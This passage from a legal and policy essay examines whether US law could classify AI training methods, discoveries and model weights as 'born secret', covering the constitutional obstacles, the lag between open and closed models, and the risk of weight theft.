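The Atomic Energy Act might already apply to some things a model writes. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model explaining how to build a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data even if it assembled the answer from public sources. They rely on the case against *The Progressive*, in which the government objected mainly to how Howard Morland had combined public information. The government could subpoena the developer to examine the model's outputs, and the Attorney General could seek an injunction.

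One legal interpretation treats open and closed models differently. If the public can download the weights and retrieve nuclear secrets from them, the weights may be "born secret", meaning classified from the moment training encoded the information. If the developer keeps the weights and can filter the outputs, perhaps only the outputs are secret.

It is hard to decide what a model "contains". A model that has memorized a secret document contains it in a fairly ordinary sense. A model that has learned physics and can work out a design when asked is more like a physicist, and the Atomic Energy Act has never treated a physicist's brain as Restricted Data. If a model counts as containing whatever users can retrieve from it, the legal status of the same file could change because a user found a better prompt.

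Zhang and Henderson seem too confident when they see a "high chance" of liability for a model's nuclear outputs. *The Progressive* was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge. The magazine also knew the government's objections before it decided to publish, whereas a developer usually does not know what its model will tell a particular user. And the Atomic Energy Act's criminal penalties depend on what the person who communicates the data intended or had reason to believe.

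Zhang and Henderson suggest that companies' own warnings could be used against them. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that models were getting substantially closer to posing serious nuclear and other weapons risks. A prosecutor could quote this to show that the company had reason to believe its model might cause injury. Perversely, a company that tests for the danger and reports it would then be easier to prosecute than one that never tests for it.

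A developer also cannot easily find out whether a model's answer is Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data Information* extends the identification rules to any person who might generate such information, but private access to the data requires a permit under the same code's *Permits for Access to Restricted Data*. Employees without access have nothing to compare the model's answers with. A government expert could check them, but telling the company which answer was right would confirm the secret, much as the Secretary of Defense's public statement confirmed Morland's article. Zhang and Henderson note that informal talks with officials may work for a few large laboratories, but they want clear thresholds and a process that smaller developers can use too.

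The Act also covers more than bombs, so a laboratory that asked a model for help with power station fuel could receive Restricted Data on enrichment. But the Act does not cover a general training method merely because the resulting model could design a weapon, since that reasoning would also make a faster computer Restricted Data.

### Export licensing

Export control is best suited to unpublished model weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the January 2025 control exempted published weights, and so left out many of the models in circulation. It adds that nobody has found a workable way to close this exemption, partly because code has some constitutional protection as speech.

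The Commerce Department could try to deny model weights the exemption for published technology, as it once did with encryption software. A developer who wanted to post weights online could make much the same First Amendment argument that Daniel Bernstein made against the encryption rules. The department would have a stronger defense than it had against Bernstein, because people can read source code much more easily than weights.

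Training methods count as technology under US export controls if an engineer needs them to develop a controlled item, so the Commerce Department could require licences before a laboratory shared them with its foreign staff. But publishing the methods would normally end the control. A finding that says only that a model can break into a certain kind of network does not teach anyone how to do it, and probably falls outside the rules. The exploit that the model wrote during the test is more likely to be covered.

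### The Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President make companies fill defense orders before other orders and allocate materials, services and facilities. It also lets officials demand information from industry. President Biden used that power in an October 2023 executive order to make developers of very large models report their training plans and safety results. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts.

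The Act is well suited to getting information from companies to the government, but not to keeping companies quiet. Its confidentiality clause restrains officials who hold a company's data, but the company can still publish it. Officials would have to impose secrecy indirectly, for example by placing a priority order for a special version of a model and adding classification rules to the contract. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, however, a supplier can refuse a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, and a laboratory could argue that its regular terms don't include secrecy.

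Officials might use the Defense Production Act to allocate all of a laboratory's computing power to defense work, leaving none for the public. To control the civilian market, the President must find that a material is scarce, that it is essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without serious disruption. Advanced chips could plausibly qualify, but model weights could not, because anyone with a copy can make another. Congress also has to renew most of the Act periodically.

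The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President block or regulate dealings in which foreigners have an interest, once he declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. This power could cover a foreign customer's use of a model, but it could not stop one American from telling another how to train it.

Congress also exempted "information or informational materials" from this power, except for some items already under export control. In 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions on the Chinese-owned app TikTok largely because of this exemption. The exemption plainly protects most research papers, but whether it protects model weights is less certain, since a court could treat them as either a digital publication or equipment.

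Mark and Scher think emergency powers might let the government restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency, but they concentrate on licensing and classification laws that would apply long before one. That seems sensible, because an emergency order can stop a transaction quickly but is a poor way to decide which future papers may be published.

### Requests backed by leverage

Requests can cover all four kinds of information because they depend only on agreement. In 2026 the government used them mostly to influence who received a model. Platformer reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to its Mythos preview from roughly 50 companies to 120. In July, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the administration before a release. He did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*),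 so outsiders cannot tell whether any limited what the company may publish. He later called the voluntary review of OpenAI's next model, Astra, a "productive process" (Axios, 2026, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*).

The terms of these arrangements can be secret too. Conner's open questions about the White House framework include whether it stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments.

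Companies have seen that the government may penalise a refusal. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms, and the administration labelled it a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced its deal for the Pentagon's classified networks. Political Bytes (2026), a minor news site, reports that a federal court in California largely sided with Anthropic, but an appeals court declined to suspend the designation during the litigation. If that is right, a company can win in the lower court and still be subject to the penalty for months.

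The First Amendment sets some limits on officials' use of informal pressure to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable, and police officers followed up with visits. The Supreme Court held that this was censorship even though the commission had no power to ban anything. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court held unanimously that officials may not use threats of enforcement to get private companies to suppress someone's speech.

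Both rulings would help a laboratory if an agency threatened its contracts to stop it from publishing a paper. They would help less if officials only asked and the company worried about what might follow. Nobody has publicly described a threat behind the NSA's reported request to pause cryptography research. A company that agrees to a request also has no reason to sue. The researchers whose papers go unpublished may have signed away any right to publish them.

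### What Andreessen and Horowitz say officials told them

The best-known claim that the government planned to classify AI comes from venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, a December 2024 interview with Bari Weiss, he described meeting with Biden administration officials in May 2024. He said they told him the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. He called the meetings "absolutely horrifying" and said they were an important reason he endorsed Trump, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024).

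His business partner, Ben Horowitz, described the exchange more fully in a February 2026 interview published by AWG, *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*. Horowitz had argued that AI is math at its core, so regulating models means outlawing some math. The official replied, "Yes, we can do that," and pointed to the 1940s restrictions on nuclear physics, some of which were still in force.

In this version, an official answers a challenge by claiming that the government has a power, which falls short of a plan to use it. Both witnesses run a firm that invests in AI and opposes strict regulation, and Horowitz was speaking almost two years after the meetings. Neither account names the official. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes a July 2024 podcast in which the two investors said they had met Jeff Zients, Jake Sullivan and Gina Raimondo, but that does not show who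 made the remark.

No official who was present seems to have replied publicly to Andreessen's account. Altman was asked about a related claim, that the administration wanted only a few large companies to build AI under its protection. "I don't think it's true," he said, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He was describing meetings he had attended, so he could not rule out what Andreessen heard in others. In March 2026 David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, answered "True" to a video of Andreessen's account, according to the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2026). Sacks had not served in the Biden administration, so his agreement adds little evidence.

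The official was partly right about the history. Congress put nuclear information under secrecy in 1946, but two years later the Atomic Energy Commission opened most of physics to unclassified work. He was probably wrong if he meant that officials could impose similar secrecy on AI without a new law.

Horowitz's point about mathematics doesn't settle much either. Andreessen had written earlier in 2024 that restricting AI meant restricting "math, software, and chips", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that everything can be described as math: "Isn't your brain just math?" (Fortune, 2024). Courts likewise look at what a text communicates and what it lets people do. A published proof is strongly protected because mathematicians read it, but that reason doesn't automatically apply to a file of several hundred billion numbers.

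The nuclear comparison also has supporters in the Trump administration. CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most powerful models to nuclear weapons at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington and linked strict controls to the risk of theft, according to an AFP story of 30 June 2026 cited in a Russian trade report (Antipov, 2026, *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе*). In that account, he was defending the existing controls and did not propose a law making AI research secret.

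### Proposals and bills

Mark and Scher give the most developed legal account of a law imposing secrecy on AI research. They examine a scheme in which Congress would let certain agencies classify AI research, including research done outside the government, and publishing classified research would be punished like publishing other classified information. They pair this with a licensing system for releasing models. Their precedent is the Atomic Energy Act. *Security Classification of Information* treats the Atomic Energy Acts as the only American statutes that set up a program to restrict the spread of information.

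Their scheme could work without the born-secret rule, since an agency would decide what to classify. But a researcher could then publish before the agency noticed. Congress closed this gap for nuclear information by making it secret from the start. Zhang and Henderson are less sure that restricting information is the right approach. They suggest that if models let an average person reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on later steps towards a weapon.

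The best-known federal bills of 2025 and 2026 stop well short of a born-secret category:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up classified testing at the Energy Department. Developers of advanced models would have to take part and hand over code and weights on request. The government's results could be secret, but developers could still publish their methods.
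- Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, from January 2025, would ban exports of AI technology and intellectual property to China. Because anyone in China can read a paper posted online, a broad interpretation could restrict publication at home.
- The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, concerns foreigners' access to technology over the internet and not what anyone may say.

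California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks but lets them remove details to protect national security.

### Drafting a born-secret law for AI

Restricted Data has a fairly clear subject. A physicist usually knows whether a calculation is about a bomb, even if the exact limits of the category are uncertain. Dangerous AI research uses the same methods as ordinary AI research, so a statute would need some other way to pick it out. It would have to define:

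- what makes information secret, such as its subject, the computing power involved or the capability it creates;
- whether it is secret from the moment it exists, or only once its author has reason to know that it is dangerous;
- who may see it, including the foreign researchers who already work on it;
- what happens to information that is already public;
- how an author can get a ruling, how quickly, and how information leaves the category.

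Suppose a doctoral student finds a way to train a model to the same level of performance with a fifth of the computing power. She tests it on a small model, using 10^21 arithmetic operations, and writes a paper.

If a statute covers "all data concerning the training of advanced AI", a researcher's paper on more efficient training is secret before she shows it to her supervisor. So is much other machine learning research, since many papers claim to make training more efficient.

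If a secrecy statute applied only to work above 10^26 operations, a researcher who discovered a more efficient training method in an experiment of 10^21 operations could publish it. A laboratory could then use her method to build, with 2 × 10^25 operations, a model that used to take 10^26, and so stay below the limit. Congress would have to keep lowering the threshold as methods improved, which would extend the statute to more and more ordinary research.

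A threshold based on capability tracks the danger more closely, but the student cannot apply it, because nobody knows whether her method works for very large models until someone spends a fortune trying it. She might commit a crime that becomes apparent only when a laboratory finishes a training run the following year. Requiring knowledge of the danger for a conviction would protect her from prison, but it would leave the paper in print.

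Suppose a company posted a model's weights before the law passed, and thousands of people have copies. If the statute exempts public information, those copies remain legal. But a hobbyist who trains the model further creates new weights. If the extra training pushes the model past the threshold, the new weights are secret from the moment training ends, even if the hobbyist has never tested them for anything dangerous.

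If the statute does not exempt public information, everyone who shares a copy of a model placed under secrecy breaks the law. The government would then have to tell people which model was secret, and anyone looking for a dangerous model would learn which one to download.

A much narrower statute could avoid most of these problems. It could protect the unpublished weights of models above a published computing threshold and let officials temporarily restrict specific discoveries, such as a working attack on a widely used cipher. Such a law would resemble the NSA's failed bill from the Carter years, which had a board and a five-year limit, more than the Atomic Energy Act. It would also leave the student's paper unrestricted, so it would fail in its purpose if the government mainly fears that rivals will learn how to train powerful models cheaply.

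### Constitutional objections and replies

Officials would first need authority from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear statutory language before an agency makes a decision of vast economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that classifying or licensing AI would require new legislation. An agency could perhaps use the Atomic Energy Act against a model that produced nuclear bomb designs, but it could hardly apply the Act to AI in general.

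With a statute in place, the main obstacle would be the legal doctrine against prior restraint. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for banning publication because of speculative risks, even existential ones. In the nuclear cases, the government could point to the damage bombs had already done. As of September 2025, Mark and Scher knew of no comparable demonstration of AI's dangers.

The constitutional objection to secrecy orders is strongest for training methods, where the harm lies several steps away and depends on what other people build. The harm from a particular discovery can be easier to prove. For example, officials could show a judge, in closed session, that an attack on a cipher decrypts real messages. The government therefore has its best constitutional argument for keeping discoveries secret, but existing statutes barely cover them outside the nuclear field.

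Mark and Scher suggest that *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) might make it easier for the government to defend a classification law. The Supreme Court let Congress bar a group from training two designated terrorist organizations in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that either planned an imminent attack. They take this to mean that the government can justify a restriction by the risk of future harm. But the Court stressed that people could still speak independently on any subject. A classification law would take away that freedom, so *Holder* supports limits on helping a dangerous organization much better than limits on publishing.

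The government would also like a court to treat its rule as content-neutral, because content-neutral rules face an easier test. Mark and Scher note that courts have often upheld restrictions on software by treating them as content-neutral. For instance, one judge refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, although the engineer argued that code is speech. A rule requiring a licence to release model weights could perhaps qualify, but a statute that makes information about AI training secret could not, because it singles out a subject.

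Such a law could also be challenged as vague, because a criminal law has to give people fair notice of what it forbids. Judge Warren rejected this argument in *The Progressive*, but the magazine had been warned about specific passages. A law based on capability would give less notice than the Atomic Energy Act, because the fact that makes the information secret may not yet be known to anyone. A classified threshold would give even less. The usual replies are to punish only people who knew of the danger and to offer quick rulings in advance. Both would help, though requesting a ruling would reveal the idea to the government.

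Takings claims against a secrecy law seem weaker than *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* might suggest. The company in that case objected that the government would disclose or use its secrets, whereas a secrecy law prevents disclosure. A better comparison may be *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), in which the Supreme Court found no taking when Congress banned the sale of eagle feathers that people already owned, partly because the owners could keep them. The same reasoning would apply to a laboratory that could still run its model internally. The laboratory would have a stronger claim if secrecy destroyed nearly all the value of a model it had spent billions to build.

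The question of whether model weights are speech gets more debate than its importance warrants. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose structural plans are functional even if its architecture is expressive. They think weights are like the structural plans, because engineers do not discuss a model one number at a time. Researchers who study how models work internally would disagree, at least about their own use of weights.

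Even if the government wins that point, a model's users still have rights as readers, and Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model. If officials suppress weights because of what the model would tell people, a court may well treat the rule as a restriction on content. The restriction would be easier to defend if officials based it on what the model can do, such as break into a network by itself.

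### Questions no court has decided

No court has ruled on several questions that would determine how far these powers go:

- whether model weights are speech, and whether publishing them for research changes the answer;
- whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional when it covers a private person's own idea;
- whether a model's answer can be Restricted Data, and if so, whether the developer or the user has communicated it;
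- whether using a model over the internet is an export;
- whether an agency "controls" information because it had access to a private model before release;
- whether a secrecy order on a purely private invention violates the First Amendment;
- when a request to an AI laboratory becomes unlawful coercion.

The export question may be the one courts are most likely to answer, because a customer who loses access to a model suffers an immediate loss and can prove it without revealing anything secret. A researcher challenging a ban on publishing a discovery would have to do so in a closed courtroom, if the government let the case continue at all.

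## How long secrecy would last and what it would cost

Even if Congress passed a secrecy law for AI and the courts upheld it, the government would gain little if a foreign laboratory worked out the same method a few months later or a spy copied the files. How long a secret lasts depends on who else is looking for it and how it might leak, and the earlier cases differ widely on both.

### What made secrecy hold

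Secrets lasted longest when few people knew them, when those people depended on the government for money or materials, when nobody abroad was close to the same discovery, and when the finished product did not reveal the secret. The table gives rough scores for the main cases and for frontier AI.

| Secret | Few people knew | Holders depended on government | No rivals close behind | Product hid the secret |
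|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's attack on ciphers | Yes | Partly | Yes, for years | Mostly |
| GCHQ's public-key methods | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Atomic bomb | No | Yes | No | No, after Hiroshima |
| Uranium centrifuges | Fairly few | Partly | No | Yes |
| Encryption software in the 1990s | No | No | No | No |
| Frontier AI training methods | No | Weakly | No | Partly |
| Frontier model weights | Possibly | Weakly | No, rivals build equivalents | Mostly |

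The absence of rivals probably matters more than the other conditions. It best explains why IBM's secret outlasted GCHQ's, although both groups were small.

A secret is much easier to keep from the public than from a rival government, which may need only one well-placed insider, so limiting how many people know it matters more against spies. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and most Americans first heard of it on the day of the Hiroshima raid. But the secrecy failed against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, attended a high-level meeting there on the latest hydrogen bomb designs, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). In January 1950 he confessed to passing weapon secrets to Moscow.

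In 1970 a Defense Science Board task force told the Pentagon that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for five years, and that others might well learn it within one year. The task force based this on judgment rather than measurement, and IBM's secret lasted far longer. A secrecy order can also stay in force after the information is no longer secret. According to a report to the US Congress, an emergency declared in December 1950 allowed patent secrecy orders to run without review until March 1979.

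### Frontier AI on the same conditions

Training methods meet the first condition poorly. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, lists three ways they spread: researchers gossip, researchers change employers, and competitors reconstruct methods from public information. A secrecy law could punish gossip and restrict job changes, but it could do little to prevent reconstruction from public information.

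Foreigners evidently make up a large enough share of the leading laboratories' staff to matter, since the June export order on Anthropic's models caused particular problems for the company's foreign employees, but there seems to be no public figure for that share. Epoch AI writes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay, and estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese company DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Shutting foreigners out of important work could send some of them home with knowledge of the methods, while letting them stay would leave the secret with people whom a foreign government might pressure through their families.

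AI laboratories also depend on the government much less than nuclear companies did. The Atomic Energy Commission controlled the data and materials that nuclear companies needed, while AI laboratories buy chips from private suppliers and sell mostly to private customers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. A company that size can afford to lose a government contract, but an export order could still hurt it.

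Competitors can learn some of an AI company's secrets by training on its products' answers. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) were enough to transfer much of one DeepSeek model's ability to smaller models, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reported that in September Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the laboratories it accuses of copying its models. A laboratory could stop most of this copying by selling only to customers it had checked, but most of the public would then lose access.

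### How far behind rivals are

Open-weight models are a convenient measure of how quickly capability spreads, since anyone can download them. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best ones had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its estimate in October 2025 was three months, but a one-month difference is too small to show a trend. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

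The best evidence on hacking ability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. On a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier, at roughly half the cost. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network would be harder to attack.

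In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months for a newer version, GLM-5.3.

| Comparison | Date of figure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 |
| Open and closed models, general ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 |
| Open and closed models, hacking (UK AISI) | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| Open and closed models, hacking (UK AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
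| Open and closed models, hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Chinese and American models, general ability (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |

The two 2026 figures for hacking come from different tests and different models, so they don't show that the lag grew between July and October. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would soon match the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April.

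Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time rivals need to catch up halves with each generation of AI. By their count, an open model took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, while the first models good at long independent tasks kept their lead for only five or six months. Three generations are weak evidence for such a trend, especially since the researchers defined them with hindsight and tested them with different benchmarks.

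The real lag may be longer than the public figures suggest. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Similarly, Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work in their own office, even though the open model Kimi K3 may beat it on their benchmarks.

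### Knowing that something is possible

Secrecy can cover a capability, meaning the fact that something can be done, or the method for doing it. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed that an atomic bomb was possible, but much of the method stayed secret. The historian Steven Shapin calls the fact that it was possible the biggest secret of all, since once that was known, any country with the same knowledge and resources could expect to succeed.

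Six days after Hiroshima, the government published the Smyth Report, which the Nuclear Museum describes as an outline of the secret sites and the basic physics. A group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had worked on radar and sonar but not on the bomb, held seminars to fill in the details. They submitted a book in 1946, according to a letter in the Princeton Alumni Weekly from the son of one of them. Security concerns delayed it until 1948, and the group agreed to drop its discussion of implosion, one of the most sensitive methods. Without access to the project, they had worked out enough from published hints to worry officials.

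Knowing that something works saves a laboratory from searching in the wrong places. Suppose a problem has ten plausible approaches, only one of which works, and each takes two months to test. A laboratory that tries them one at a time needs 11 months on average. If a competitor's product rules out all but two, the average falls to three months, even though the competitor has published nothing. Even a product that rules out nothing gives managers a reason to keep paying for the search after the first few failures.

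Epoch AI describes "four minute mile" effects, in which showing that something is possible helps others do it soon after, and gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power.

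Hiding the capability would therefore delay rivals more than hiding only the method, but it is much harder. A company cannot sell a model without showing what it can do, and the government cannot ask people to replace their ciphers without hinting that someone has found an attack. Companies also disclose capabilities for good reasons. In August, Anthropic's risk report described an unreleased system called Model 2, which was more capable than Mythos 5 according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Both the public and competitors learned that such a model existed.

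### An estimate of the delay

A simple calculation shows roughly how much time secrecy about methods could buy. It makes four assumptions:

- A rival starts work when the leading laboratory releases a model and thereby shows what is possible.
- The rival first has to work out the method and then needs three months to train its own model. Epoch AI uses three months as an illustration.
- The rival has enough computing power.
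- A strict secrecy law would double the time the rival needs to work out the method. This figure is a guess, since nobody has measured the effect.

If a rival is now *L* months behind the leading laboratory, it spends *L* − 3 of those months working out the method. The rival could skip that stage if the laboratory published everything on the day of release, so the companies' own secrecy already delays it by *L* − 3 months. A law that doubled the length of that stage would add another *L* − 3 months.

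| Lag today | Lag if the method were public | Bought by company secrecy | Added by a secrecy law | Lag under the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 1 month | 1 month | 5 months |
| 7 months | 3 months | 4 months | 4 months | 11 months |
| 14 months | 3 months | 11 months | 11 months | 25 months |

A secrecy law would add about one month if we use the lag Epoch measured in May, and four months if we use the average Chinese lag. The 14-month row is based on the largest gap since 2023, so it is close to the best supporters could hope for.

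These figures are probably too high for most rivals, because a shortage of chips causes part of the lag. Epoch reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing last year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the maker of the GLM models) combined. If chips account for two months of a seven-month lag, secrecy about methods accounts for only two of the remaining five, and doubling that part would add two months instead of four. Rivals also start work before the release, using rumors and their own research. The private benchmarks, however, suggest the figures may be too low. If a lag that looks like four months is closer to eight, the law would add about five months.

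The calculation also measures time from a model's release. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, and a company can use a model internally during that time. A government could lengthen this period simply by asking for a later release. Each month of waiting might delay rivals by a month, provided they did not learn of the model or make the same discovery themselves, but it would also delay access for customers and outside researchers.

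### Stolen weights and laboratory security

A rival who steals a complete description of the method still has to train a model, so the lag falls to about three months. A rival who steals the weights can skip the training and use the model immediately if it has enough computers to run it. The seven-month lead then shrinks to however long the theft took, and a spy could copy the weights before the model is even released.

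Theft matters more in this calculation than the leaks a secrecy law would prevent. In the seven-month case, the law extends the lead to 11 months. But if there is an even chance that a rival steals the weights immediately, the average lead is only 5.5 months, less than the seven months a company with secure weights would have without the law. The risk of theft outweighs the law's benefit when it exceeds about 36 percent, or 20 percent in the four-month case.

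The estimate somewhat overstates the value of stolen weights, because a thief gets one model and not the knowledge to build its successor. But the thief can train the stolen model further, remove its safeguards and generate unlimited answers to train other models.

The research organization RAND (2024) describes 38 ways attackers might steal AI model weights, ranging from simple deception to a military takeover. It rates five kinds of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. An amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a laboratory's machine learning software, while the most capable state might have more than an 80 percent chance. RAND proposes five matching levels of security, the highest of which would need some measures that were not yet feasible at the time.

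On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. A Reuters story carried by Daily Sabah said the report relied on two unnamed people and that Reuters could not confirm it. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, also said on the record that they were not fully at level 3. She said this was well below what they would need against a state like China. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers, and it doubted that any leading developer had reached the necessary level. None of this shows that anyone has stolen a model, but the companies can hardly assume that the chance of theft is low.

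Rosen said that better security would mean cutting some systems off from outside networks, checking suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access to the models, all of which could slow development. In the estimate, each month of delay from such rules shortens the leading laboratory's lead by a month, and a four-month lead leaves little room for delay.

Jason Ross Arnold has written at length about the harm of excessive government secrecy, but he still thinks the benefits outweigh the harm in this case. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues that secure data centers take years to build while models improve in months, so it would be too late to start once the danger is obvious. His proposal is mainly about guarding systems, and most of it does not require forbidding researchers to publish. People often argue for guarding weights and for a secrecy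 law together, but each needs its own evidence.

### What the extra months are worth

The best argument for secrecy is that it gives defenders time. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. Once someone publishes the weights of a dangerous model, users can remove its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor them. Even a few months' delay could let a software company find and fix the flaws that the model would have found.

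Epoch tested how badly defenders need that time. In a report listed on 29 October, researchers gave the open model GLM-5.3 the security fixes for Firefox that were already public but had not yet reached users in an update. The model turned them into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. This supports keeping a fix secret until users have it. It also shows that an open model, which no American secrecy law could now withdraw, is already good enough to do serious harm.

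Critics conclude from results like this that restricting frontier models is pointless. Tom Uren makes this argument in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), citing a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that organizations must prepare for such attacks now. The best reply is that open models are still behind. A joint evaluation by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models on hacking tests, and CAISI had reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2. Uren is right that restrictions cannot prevent these capabilities from spreading, but they can still delay it. The value of restrictions then depends on whether defenders can use a delay of that length.

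Defenders can often patch ordinary software quickly, so even one extra month of secrecy is useful. Replacing ciphers takes much longer. The federal government's timetable runs to 2035, and none of the periods of secrecy in the table comes close to lasting that long. Keeping an attack on those ciphers secret might protect the first organizations to switch, but the slowest would probably still be exposed when a rival discovered the attack.

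Openness can help defenders too. UK AISI points out that an organization can run an open-weight model without sending data to the developer, and can adapt it to a specific task. In a draft, ekr (2026) judges that AI currently favors attackers, but also argues that trusted developers need to keep providing open-weight models, because users would otherwise have to rely on models from people they have less reason to trust. American secrecy could increase that reliance if the best downloadable models are Chinese.

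### Research and outside checks

Patent secrecy in the 1940s seems to have reduced later invention in the United States, and secrecy about AI could do similar damage to safety research. Some of that research, including part of the work of AISI's model transparency team, requires access to model weights. A law that covered training methods would also stop researchers from telling one another which methods produce unsafe models. FAS's *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy* reports that the task force thought the Pentagon would benefit from reducing its classified technical information by perhaps 90 percent. The task force also suspected that the country would gain more than it lost from complete openness, but judged the idea impractical.

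Supporters of secrecy can answer that researchers don't need publication to do their work. A government could give selected experts access to models inside secure facilities, as it does for nuclear weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called on 4 December for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, and they might learn more than any reader of a published report. The weakness of this arrangement is that the company or agency being examined would help decide who got in and what they could say afterwards, and nobody outside could repeat their tests.

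The public would also lose information that companies now disclose voluntarily. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. Anthropic also said it saw signs that its models were speeding up AI research. Under a law that made findings about capability secret, it might have had to limit those warnings to officials. Congress could arrange for a few members to be briefed, but the rest would vote on budgets and laws without knowing what existed. The Manhattan Project shows that a democracy can hide even an enormous program this way. But that was a wartime project, and secrecy about AI would have no obvious end date.

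### Who would have the secret

If only one company and a few agencies had access to a secret AI capability, they could gain military, commercial and political advantages before anyone else knew it existed and could object. Epoch AI expects that leading companies will increasingly use their best models to speed up their own research, which could widen their lead even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. The officials who benefited from secrecy would often also decide whether it was still necessary.

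Arnold replies that power could become concentrated anyway. If China built or stole the most capable systems first, it might gain a lasting military and economic advantage, which he considers a much worse outcome. This is a serious argument for protecting model weights from spies. It is a weaker argument for keeping Congress, courts and independent scientists uninformed, because they don't need a copy of the model to know what it can do and who is using it.
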